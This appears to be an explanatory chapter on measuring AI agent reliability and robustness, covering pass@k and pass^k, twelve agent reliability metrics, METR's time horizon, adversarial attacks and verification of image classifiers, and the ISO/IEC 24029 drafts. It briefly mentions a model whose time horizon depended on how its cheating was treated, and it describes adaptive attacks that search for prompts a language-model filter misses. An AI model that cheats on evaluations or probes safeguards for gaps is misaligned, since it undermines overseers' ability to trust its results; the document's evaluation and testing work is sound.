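Two measures of repeated runs, pass@k and pass^k, have almost the same name. Pass@k, the older one, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It comes from tests of code generation and generalises the pass@3 rule. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), which contains the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues examined, introduced it for work such as customer service. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for repeated attacks, and pass^k is pᵏ.

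If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 99.97 per cent, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^k) is 32.8 per cent. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can run automatic checks on five candidate repairs and keep one that works. A retailer should use pass^k, because five customers with the same problem each get one conversation and all expect the right answer.

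Evaluators calculate either measure for each task, then average the results. The agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50 per cent on both measures, whatever the value of k. The agent that has a 50 per cent chance of success on every attempt scores 96.9 per cent on pass@5 and 3.1 per cent on pass^5.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites GPT-4o's results on τ-bench's retail tasks, where it succeeded on a single attempt 61 per cent of the time and on all eight attempts 25 per cent of the time. If its chance of success had been 61 per cent on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only about 2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and mostly failed on others. *Beyond pass@1* labels the 25 per cent figure "pass@8", although pass@8 can never be lower than the success rate for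 one attempt.

The gap between the two measures is a poor indicator of quality by itself. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 tasks in one category. It solved 15 tasks every time and another 11 once or twice, for a pass^3 of 31 per cent and a pass@3 of 54 per cent. In another category, with 18 tasks, it failed every attempt, so the gap was zero.

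### Estimating pass^k

If evaluators have exactly k runs of each task, pass^k is simply the share of tasks that the agent solved every time. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests programming for business software, uses five runs this way. With more runs than k, the obvious method is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, but the result is too high on average. An unbiased estimate for n runs with c successes is:

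pass^k = (ways to choose k runs from the c successes) / (ways to choose k runs from all n)

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten. The unbiased estimate of pass^8, the chance that eight runs all succeed, is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent, whereas raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 16.8 per cent. *AgentWorld* concludes from this that eight users in a row have only a 2.2 per cent chance of good service, but ten runs are too few to establish that. The unbiased estimate is 0 after seven successes or fewer, 2.2 per cent after eight, 20 per cent after nine and 100 per cent after ten. If the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent, the average of these values, weighted by how often each occurs, is the correct 16.8 per cent. The method therefore works over hundreds of tasks, but its estimate for a single task is very imprecise.

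The formula also assumes that the runs are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. For example, if a laboratory does not reset the order database after an agent issues a refund, the next run will start with the customer already refunded.

Attempts can also share conditions that nobody recorded. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that variation in these shared conditions makes pass^k higher than pᵏ. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but its hosting company has an outage on one day in ten. If a laboratory spreads its tasks over many days but makes all five attempts at each task on the same day, it will find a pass^5 of about 90 per cent. If it makes each attempt on a different day, it will find about 59 per cent.

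Laboratories have to agree on whether service errors count as failures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark with 507 business tasks and 20 attempts at each, counts them. If service errors cause 1 per cent of attempts to fail, even a perfect agent's pass^20, the probability that all 20 attempts succeed, falls to 82 per cent. That is the right figure for a retailer that depends on the service, but it could mislead someone comparing two models.

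### Twelve metrics for agents

A retailer wants to know whether an agent succeeds repeatedly, but it may also care whether costs are steady, whether the agent can tell when it has failed, and how bad its mistakes are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics in four groups, based on how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control handle such questions.

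The paper uses "reliability" for all four groups, which is broader than the ISO definition. Its robustness metrics cover ordinary variation and faults but not attacks. It uses "safety" to mean only how often and how badly an agent breaks rules during legitimate work. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
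| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that would have to change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and similar resources |
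| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, within groups of similar confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
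| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with a violation |

Rabanser and colleagues use an example from code review to distinguish the predictability metrics. Two agents are each right 70 per cent of the time. The first always states 70 per cent confidence, while the second states 95 per cent when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong. The first has perfect calibration and the second scores only 0.875, but the second is far more useful because its user can accept the confident answers and check the rest. Its discrimination score is a perfect 1, and its Brier score is 0.97, compared with 0.79 for the first agent.

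The first agent's discrimination score depends on how the laboratory treats ties. Most statistical software counts a tie as half, which gives 0.5, the same as guessing. Rabanser and colleagues' published formula gives no credit for ties, so a laboratory that followed it literally would report 0. Agents often repeat the same few confidence values, so a standard would have to specify how to count ties.

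The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is the average of outcomes, actions and resources, and the two action metrics together make up one third of it. Robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is based on the Brier score alone.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 per cent. They calculate safety separately:

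safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. The catastrophic agent therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks, although most retailers would much prefer the second agent. Keeping safety out of the overall score is sensible, but the separate score has the same weakness, so evaluators should also publish the number of severe violations.

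### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a general-assistance benchmark that involves web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in them.

Each agent ran each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, they reworded each instruction five ways, with typos and abbreviations, then changed data formats, and then made tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for rule violations.

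Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes such as difficulty.

The results were uneven across the four groups. Outcome consistency was low for all models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. The cost of a run varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One possible reason is that larger models can solve a task in more ways. Another is that a model that fails a hard task every time scores as perfectly consistent on it.

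Calibration clearly improved, most in Claude models, although every model was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had even a modest ability to pick out the tasks they had got right. A retailer that wants its refund agent to pass doubtful cases to a clerk can't yet rely on most models' confidence to identify those cases.

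Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

In the robustness tests, rewording an instruction hurt some models' performance far more than others'. Most models scored close to 1 on the tests with faults and changed environments, but the fault test was mild. The software made 20 per cent of calls fail at first, then retried each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. According to the published code, an agent would see a failure in only 2.1 per cent of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and in about four out of five runs with ten calls it would see none.

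Fault and environment robustness together make up two ninths of the overall score, and a metric near its maximum can't improve much. Some of the slow progress in the headline result therefore comes from how the score is constructed. The evidence that reliability has lagged is stronger for outcome consistency and for discrimination on GAIA, where models had plenty of room to improve.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample and that another scaffold could give different results. They also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. They have not yet validated the safety metrics against human judgement. They also found that benchmark errors affect predictability scores. Nearly every agent scored better on the 26 checked airline tasks than on all 50, because an agent that is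 right but marked wrong looks overconfident.

### How the number of runs changes outcome consistency

Outcome consistency should be 1 for an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and 0 for an agent that has an even chance of solving each task. But a laboratory estimates each task's success rate from a limited number of runs, K, and chance makes these estimates more extreme than the true rates. In five runs, the closest the second agent can get to succeeding half the time is two or three successes, which gives a score of 0.04 instead of 0.

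The average size of this error follows from a short derivation. Let p be the true success rate on a task and q the observed rate in K independent runs. The average of q is p, and its variance is p(1 − p)/K. The average of a squared quantity equals its squared average plus its variance, so:

average of (2q − 1)² = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

When an agent has a 0.5 probability of success (p = 0.5) and runs each task five times (K = 5), its true consistency is 0 but its average score is 0.2. With 20 runs per task, the average score falls to 0.05. With one run per task, every agent scores 1, the maximum.

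Two laboratories can thus report different consistency for the same agent only because one could afford more runs. They can agree on K, or they can correct for it. Since 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − (2p − 1)², the formula rearranges to:

corrected consistency = (K × reported consistency − 1) / (K − 1)

The correction changes a reported 0.60 from five runs to 0.50. It can produce negative values for single tasks, so laboratories should apply it to the average over a whole benchmark.

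Rabanser and colleagues state that their metric uses the biased form of the variance. Because they ran every model five times, the bias shrinks the expected differences between models by a fifth but leaves their expected ranking unchanged. Readers found a separate mistake in an early preprint's calculation of outcome consistency, which is another reason to record which version of a formula produced a score.

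In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same researchers asked NIST to require repeated runs rather than leave them optional. For results to be comparable, the requirement would also need to set the number of runs or prescribe the correction.

### Whether better models make reliability metrics redundant

One view is that developers should simply make models more capable and don't need to measure reliability separately. A model that solved every task every time would be perfectly consistent, and full confidence in its answers would always be justified.

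Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect model but consider it nearly irrelevant in practice. Models are still far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Two models with equal accuracy below 100 per cent can differ in reliability as much as the two agents that each solve half of the retailer's tasks.

That reply is convincing for models with equal accuracy. When accuracy differs, the metrics depend on it more than Rabanser and colleagues intend. For an agent with the same chance of success on every task, raising that chance from 60 to 90 per cent raises its true outcome consistency from 0.04 to 0.64. If the agent always states its own success rate as its confidence, its Brier score also rises, from 0.76 to 0.91. But raising the chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent lowers consistency from 0.64 to 0, although any user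 would prefer the improved agent.

Flat consistency scores could therefore partly reflect progress on hard tasks, as models move from never solving them to solving them sometimes. Comparing models with similar accuracy would avoid this problem. So would publishing pass^k alongside consistency, because an agent can't raise its pass^k by failing every time.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that consistency isn't always desirable by letting evaluators change the metrics' weights or leave a metric out. Otherwise, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well despite being useless. This flexibility is sensible for evaluating one product, but laboratories that use different weights can't compare their overall scores.

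### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon relates success to the length of a task. The measure appeared earlier in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon depended on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. A model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

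success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80 per cent:

80 per cent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

On the old version of the suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. If β were 1, the same 50 per cent horizon would give an 80 per cent horizon of 72 minutes.

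A shallow curve can mean that a model does unusually well on long tasks, or that it failed a few easy ones. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails some of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower everywhere. That lowers the 80 per cent horizon and raises the 50 per cent one.

METR demonstrated the effect by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better, the 50 per cent horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Fitting alternative curves that METR considers reasonable lowers recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raises their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

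In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the main developers of the time-horizon method described its limits. A five-hour horizon means that a model has even odds of completing work that would take a person five hours, not that it can work alone for that long. The model usually finishes much sooner. Horizons also depend on the type of work and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. For Opus 4.5, the 95 per cent interval for the horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

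A new suite narrowed that interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes, around an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. However, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. The estimates also still depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. By February, the new suite was already "nearly saturated", according to a METR progress report (2026).

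The 80 per cent horizon allows one failure in five, but the January note says that some tasks need a success rate of 98 per cent or more before they are worth automating. METR can't estimate a 99 per cent horizon with its present tasks, because that would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1 per cent of them. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99 per cent isn't a sound way to get the figure either, since the formula gives about seven seconds.

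Time horizons also don't distinguish between the two agents with 50 per cent accuracy. A model that always completes half of all five-hour tasks and never completes the rest can have the same 50 per cent horizon as a model with an even chance on each. Because METR has models attempt tasks repeatedly, it could also publish pass^k for each range of task lengths. *Beyond pass@1* proposes this kind of measurement.

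### Reliability over a period of use

The ISO definition of reliability refers to performance without failure over a given time interval, and five runs in one afternoon cover very little time. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the system as actually deployed. Average benchmark accuracy doesn't supply these.

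For the refund agent, failure would have to include more than wrong refunds. Pan and colleagues would also count it as a failure if the agent paid the right customer without checking her identity. If the agent detected that it lacked the information to decide and requested help from a person, they would count that as a success. The retailer would need to limit such requests, or an agent that sent every case to a clerk would look perfectly reliable.

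The evidence must also include how much the system was used. Ten wrong refunds in a month could be a good result for 100,000 conversations and a terrible one for 50, but Pan and colleagues note that incident reports rarely include the amount of use. Rabanser and colleagues note that classical reliability engineering needs a fixed definition of failure and a known pattern of use. They present their metrics as a first step for agents, which don't yet have either.

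Three months of good results are evidence only about the version of the agent that produced them. Pan and colleagues want the retailer to document any change to the model, the instructions or the payment tool, and to retest every part the change affects.

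## Measuring robustness

A retailer whose refund agent has performed well for three months knows how it handles the customers and conditions of those months. To find out how it would handle different ones, testers have to vary the customers and conditions deliberately and measure how well the agent still performs.

### Natural variation, shift and attack

The refund agent's normal work includes natural variation in its input, such as typos, abbreviations and pasted web addresses. A shift changes the kind of input the agent receives, for example when the retailer opens in Portugal or changes the date format in its order database. In an attack, someone searches for an input that makes the agent fail.

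In its draft of part 3 of the 24029 series on neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025) distinguishes variation from shift using the example of a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Background talk and cheap microphones are variation within the intended domain, while Austrian German is a shift because it lies outside that domain. A change in the proportions of familiar types of recording is also a shift. If developers expected equal numbers of men and women but 80 per cent of speakers are men, overall accuracy may change.

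The draft also places attacks inside the intended domain, which obscures a difference in scoring. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) averages a classifier's accuracy over many types and severities of natural image corruption. For attacks, it counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly whatever the attacker tries.

A robustness score can depend more on whether testers report the average or the worst case than on which model they test. Suppose testers write 20 versions of every refund request and the agent handles 95 per cent of them correctly. If its failures fall at random, it handles all 20 versions correctly for only 36 per cent of the requests (0.95²⁰). A retailer worried about typos can use the average, but the worst-case figure better reflects the risk from a fraudster who keeps rewording a request.

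### The permitted changes, their size and the floor

Researchers developed the most exact definitions of robustness while studying image classifiers. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change in a stated perturbation set. In symbols, an image x with correct label y counts only if the classifier f satisfies f(x + δ) = y for every change δ in the set Δ.

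The set usually contains all changes up to some size ε, and testers measure size in several ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any value in the image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values per image, which testers scale to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by about 3 per cent of its range. An L2 limit of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or all of them by 0.9 per cent. Neither set contains the other, so a classifier can do better on one and worse on the other.

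The size of a perturbation matters as much as its type. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-10 at several L∞ limits. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 44.8 per cent with GradAlign and 40.2 per cent with FreeAT. At 16/255, it was 19.6 per cent with GradAlign and zero with FreeAT. The methods would look nearly equal if results were reported only at 8/255.

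A robustness claim should also include a minimum success rate. Suppose that typos lower one refund agent's success rate from 99 to 94 per cent and another's from 70 to 69. The second agent has the smaller drop, but a retailer would still prefer the first because it handles far more requests correctly. Dividing accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues do for faults, environments and prompts, has the same weakness. A usable claim would be that the agent handles at least 90 per cent of requests correctly when each message contains up to three typos.

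### Attacks give an upper bound

Calculating robust accuracy exactly is feasible only for small networks, so testers usually attack the classifier instead. The gradient of its error shows how to change each value in the image to increase the error. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker changes the image slightly in that direction, moves it back into the permitted set if it has left, and repeats.

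If an attack makes the model mislabel an image, the image is not robust, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is robust, because the attack may be too weak. The share of images that survive the attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

Weak attacks have led many researchers to overestimate robustness. In late 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard listed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00 per cent under attack. Four published defences on the same list scored no more than 1.35 per cent under attack. A defence can seem to work because it makes the gradient useless to standard attacks, even though the network is as fragile as before. Testers can get round this with an adaptive attack, which they design for one particular defence. Croce and colleagues cite work showing that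 new adaptive attacks broke many defences whose developers had already tried adaptive testing.

AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically and maximise different measures of error. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs, so it can defeat some defences that work only by making the gradient less useful to an attacker. Testers have no settings to tune, which removes one source of disagreement between laboratories.

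A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to every defence. RobustBench therefore excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation procedure before they produce an output. AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable, and the leaderboard accepts lower scores from outside testers. These precautions make the scores more trustworthy, but the leaderboard can't show whether an excluded type of defence works better.

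*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The developers of these models added attacked images to the training data. The table lists the most robust model in each category.

| Images and permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ up to 8/255 | 93.6 per cent | 75.28 per cent |
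| CIFAR-10, L2 up to 0.5 | 95.51 per cent | 87.28 per cent |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ up to 8/255 | 75.13 per cent | 44.78 per cent |
| ImageNet, L∞ up to 4/255 | 78.80 per cent | 62.12 per cent |

The best figure in the first row was 65.87 per cent in late 2020, so there has been progress. But Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024, and the figures may reflect how much attention the benchmark now gets more than what developers could achieve.

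Making a model robust also lowers its ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, the robust models labelled unaltered images correctly 8.5 percentage points less often, on average, than ordinary models with the same architecture. Bunzel took the ordinary models' figures from published sources with different training recipes, so some of that gap may have other causes. The gap is still large enough that a buyer should ask for a model's ordinary accuracy as well as its robustness.

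Small departures from the protocol can change a close ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a shortened AutoAttack, without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100, and reports accuracies about half a point higher than RobustBench does. Its comparisons between its own models are still fair, because it used the same attacks on all of them. But on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 in late 2020, only 0.26 points separated ninth place from eleventh, so an extra half point would have moved the eleventh model up to ninth without making it more robust.

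The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source library from which testers choose their own attacks and settings. This makes it more flexible than AutoAttack and useful for systems that RobustBench excludes. Because testers' choices vary, naming ART, like naming Inspect, is not enough to describe a result. Readers also need the attack, the permitted change, the number of steps and the step size.

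Specialists disagree about whether to attack a model in ways it was not trained to resist. Croce and colleagues treat such tests, and very large changes, as flaws in an earlier benchmark. *Auto-ART* (2026) takes ten models from the L∞ leaderboard and also tests them with changes measured by L2 and by L1, the sum of the absolute changes. It argues that a single norm can hide a model's worst failures. Croce and colleagues' narrower approach is fairer when the aim is to find the best training method for a stated threat. The broader test is more useful to a company deploying the model, since attackers won't restrict themselves to the norm the model's developers chose. Very large changes are harder to justify for either purpose, because they can alter an image so much that the original label no longer fits.

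### Proofs give a lower bound

Formal verification tries to prove that no permitted change to an image alters the label the model gives it. If the tool runs out of time, the image remains unresolved, so the share of images with a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Most leading tools start with the range of values that each part of the image may take, then calculate the range that each later part of the network must stay within. If the correct label's score always stays above the others, the image is robust. The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ranges. For example, if a network computes x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. If the tool splits x into a lower and an upper half and handles each separately, the range shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5. This technique, called branch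 and bound, repeats such splits until the tool finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. Better tools also track how quantities depend on each other, which solves this example without splitting.

The verification competition VNN-COMP compares these tools every year, using standard file formats and hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven. Each problem combines a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Teams earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer.

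The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using the coding agent Claude Code.

The success rate of 94 per cent applies to the competition's benchmarks, not to all the networks in use. Participants voted on which benchmarks to include, and a deliberately simple baseline solved 46 per cent of the problems. The networks are also small compared with language models, which commonly have billions of parameters. One benchmark uses networks of about 13,000 parameters that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Another uses two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models but have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but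 some of the problems for it allow a change to only one pixel.

Proofs also depend on correct software. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one. The organisers generally don't know the right answer beforehand, so they detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Rounding can change the result of even that check. In 2026, the organisers ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software and stopped counting near misses as evidence against another tool's proof.

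Attacks and proofs together give a range for a network's true robust accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include results for two CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ limit of 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. For the standard network, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.04 per cent of images and ran out of time on 6.58 per cent. For a wider version, it proved 60.28 per cent and ran out of time on 14.33 per cent. If the tool settled every other image, the true robust accuracy lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent for the standard network and between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent for the wider one. The standard network has the higher certified score, but the wider one may be more robust and just harder to verify.

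Comparing one model's upper bound with another's lower bound is a worse mistake. At 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has an upper bound of 75.28 per cent, and the better of two networks in the VNN-COMP report has a lower bound of 35.49 per cent. The 40-point gap doesn't measure the difference in their robustness, because nobody has proved how far the first model's true figure lies below 75 per cent. The second network's true figure can't be much above 36.8 per cent, because few images remained unresolved.

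### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify larger networks because it needs only their outputs. The tester makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the most common label as the answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be a lower limit on the probability of the most common label and pB an upper limit on the probability of any other. No change with an L2 size below R can then alter the answer:

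R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The inverse of the normal distribution, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 2.326 for pA = 0.99 and −2.326 for pB = 0.01. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The formula follows from the fact that a change of size d shifts all the noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the leading label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raises its rival's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). In the example, both probabilities are 50 per cent when d reaches 1.16.

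The certificate covers the procedure that votes over noisy copies, not the original classifier. For one image at a time, it shows that the answer stays the same under changes that are small in L2, but not that the answer is correct. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 3 per cent of the range is a change of about 1.66 in L2, which is outside the radius. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, a uniform change of 0.3 per cent reaches the limit. A slight rotation can easily exceed it, even though a person would see the same object.

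The certified radius also depends on how many noisy copies the tester samples, because the tester can only estimate pA from them. Even if every copy gets the same label, the tester needs 688 copies to conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that pA is at least 0.99. With 100,000 copies, all given the same label, the lower limit rises to about 0.99993 and the radius to about 1.91. Two laboratories can therefore certify different radii for the same classifier and image because one sampled more copies. More noise can also increase the radius, but it hides detail and so tends to lower accuracy. Laboratories should report σ, the number of copies and the confidence level.

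### Why prompts are harder

Testers can change a prompt's wording, format or language much as they change an image, but they have no good equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an image may be altered. The number of altered characters is a poor guide to whether two prompts mean the same thing. Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days, and a customer writes that she bought a kettle 15 days ago. Changing 15 to 45 alters one character and makes her request invalid, while translating the message into Portuguese alters nearly every character and leaves the correct outcome unchanged.

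One alternative is to measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model produces to represent sentences. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP uses embeddings to verify small text classifiers, including one that detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. For a given sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the embeddings of generated variants with typos, word changes or paraphrasing. A tool then tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

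The proof covers the small classifier, not the language model that produced the embeddings. Some points in the box may correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside it. The benchmark therefore still depends on a judgement about which prompts are equivalent, made when the paraphrases are chosen.

Testers have to rely on examples for language models themselves. ISO/IEC's draft describes tests in which a program swaps neighbouring letters in a request or adds a random web address to it, then checks whether the output changes. These tests are easy to run because they need no answer key, but an agent that wrongly refuses both versions of a request will pass.

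Random variation can look like sensitivity to wording. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every attempt, whatever the wording. If testers run the original and a reworded version of each prompt once, the outcomes will differ on 18 per cent of prompts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Testers also need to repeat the original prompt and compare how often outcomes differ between wordings with how often they differ between identical runs.

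A change in behaviour after a rewording is not a fault if the new wording adds information that a good agent should respond to. For example, when UK AISI added a sentence that made the limits of its simulated hacking task explicit, GPT-6 Astra carried far fewer attacks to the last stage. Rabanser and colleagues meant their rewordings to leave the task unchanged, so the losses they found in some models are better evidence of poor robustness. Where software writes the paraphrases, people should check a sample to confirm that the correct outcome has not changed. Translations need this check too, including those in joint tests by several institutes.

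The lessons from image defences also apply to filters and other safeguards for language models. Testing a filter on a fixed list of known attacks shows only how it handles that list, and an attacker who knows how the filter works can search for prompts it misses. An adaptive test gives testers the same knowledge and a stated budget. The resulting attack success rate still reflects only the attacks those testers found, and no verification tool yet provides a corresponding lower bound on a large language model's robustness.

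### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 is an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which require the organisation to specify the expected response to each change before attempting a proof. Part 3, which ISO/IEC circulated as a draft for comment in December 2025, covers statistical methods. These can explore a wider range of conditions but can't guarantee that no failure remains.

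Under the draft, organisations document the system's intended domain and the changes it should withstand. They must set a threshold before the assessment and justify it. They then test each change separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations. For the refund agent, this would mean testing it with typos, with Portuguese, and with typos in Portuguese.

Organisations can compare a system's performance under normal and altered conditions, count how many targeted tests it fails, or estimate the probability of a failure by sampling. If 3,000 random changes cause no failure, for example, the failure rate for such changes is probably below 0.1 per cent. A low estimate is much more reassuring about ordinary variation than about attacks, because an attacker needs to find only one change that causes a failure.

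Under the draft, when deployment changes a network's numerical precision, the organisation should also check that the network still meets its thresholds. This would apply to a hosting company that quantises a model. Once the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and test again, more often where the risk is higher.

These requirements would make reports more complete, but their results would still be hard to compare. The draft sets no numerical thresholds, so two organisations can follow it, test the same network and reach opposite conclusions. For attacks, it calls for the error rate at a fixed maximum change and suggests methods that include the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes a single step. An organisation that used only this method could report a far higher robust accuracy than one that ran AutoAttack. The draft also suggests that low uncertainty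 in a model's outputs indicates robustness, which is doubtful because outputs can be wrong even when uncertainty is low. It sensibly restricts two other techniques, based on how well classes separate and on the curvature of the output space, to comparing models.

### Gains on one metric need not carry over

Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, funded a Stanford team to examine whether a model that improves on one robustness test also becomes more robust in general. The team studied more than 500 image models, which identified animal species, classified cancer in medical images or recognised types of land use in satellite images.

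The team measured accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, detection of very different data, calibration, and resistance to attack. Almost every change to the training improved only one of these five measures. For example, adding edited copies of the training images affected accuracy on slightly different data, but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of very different data.

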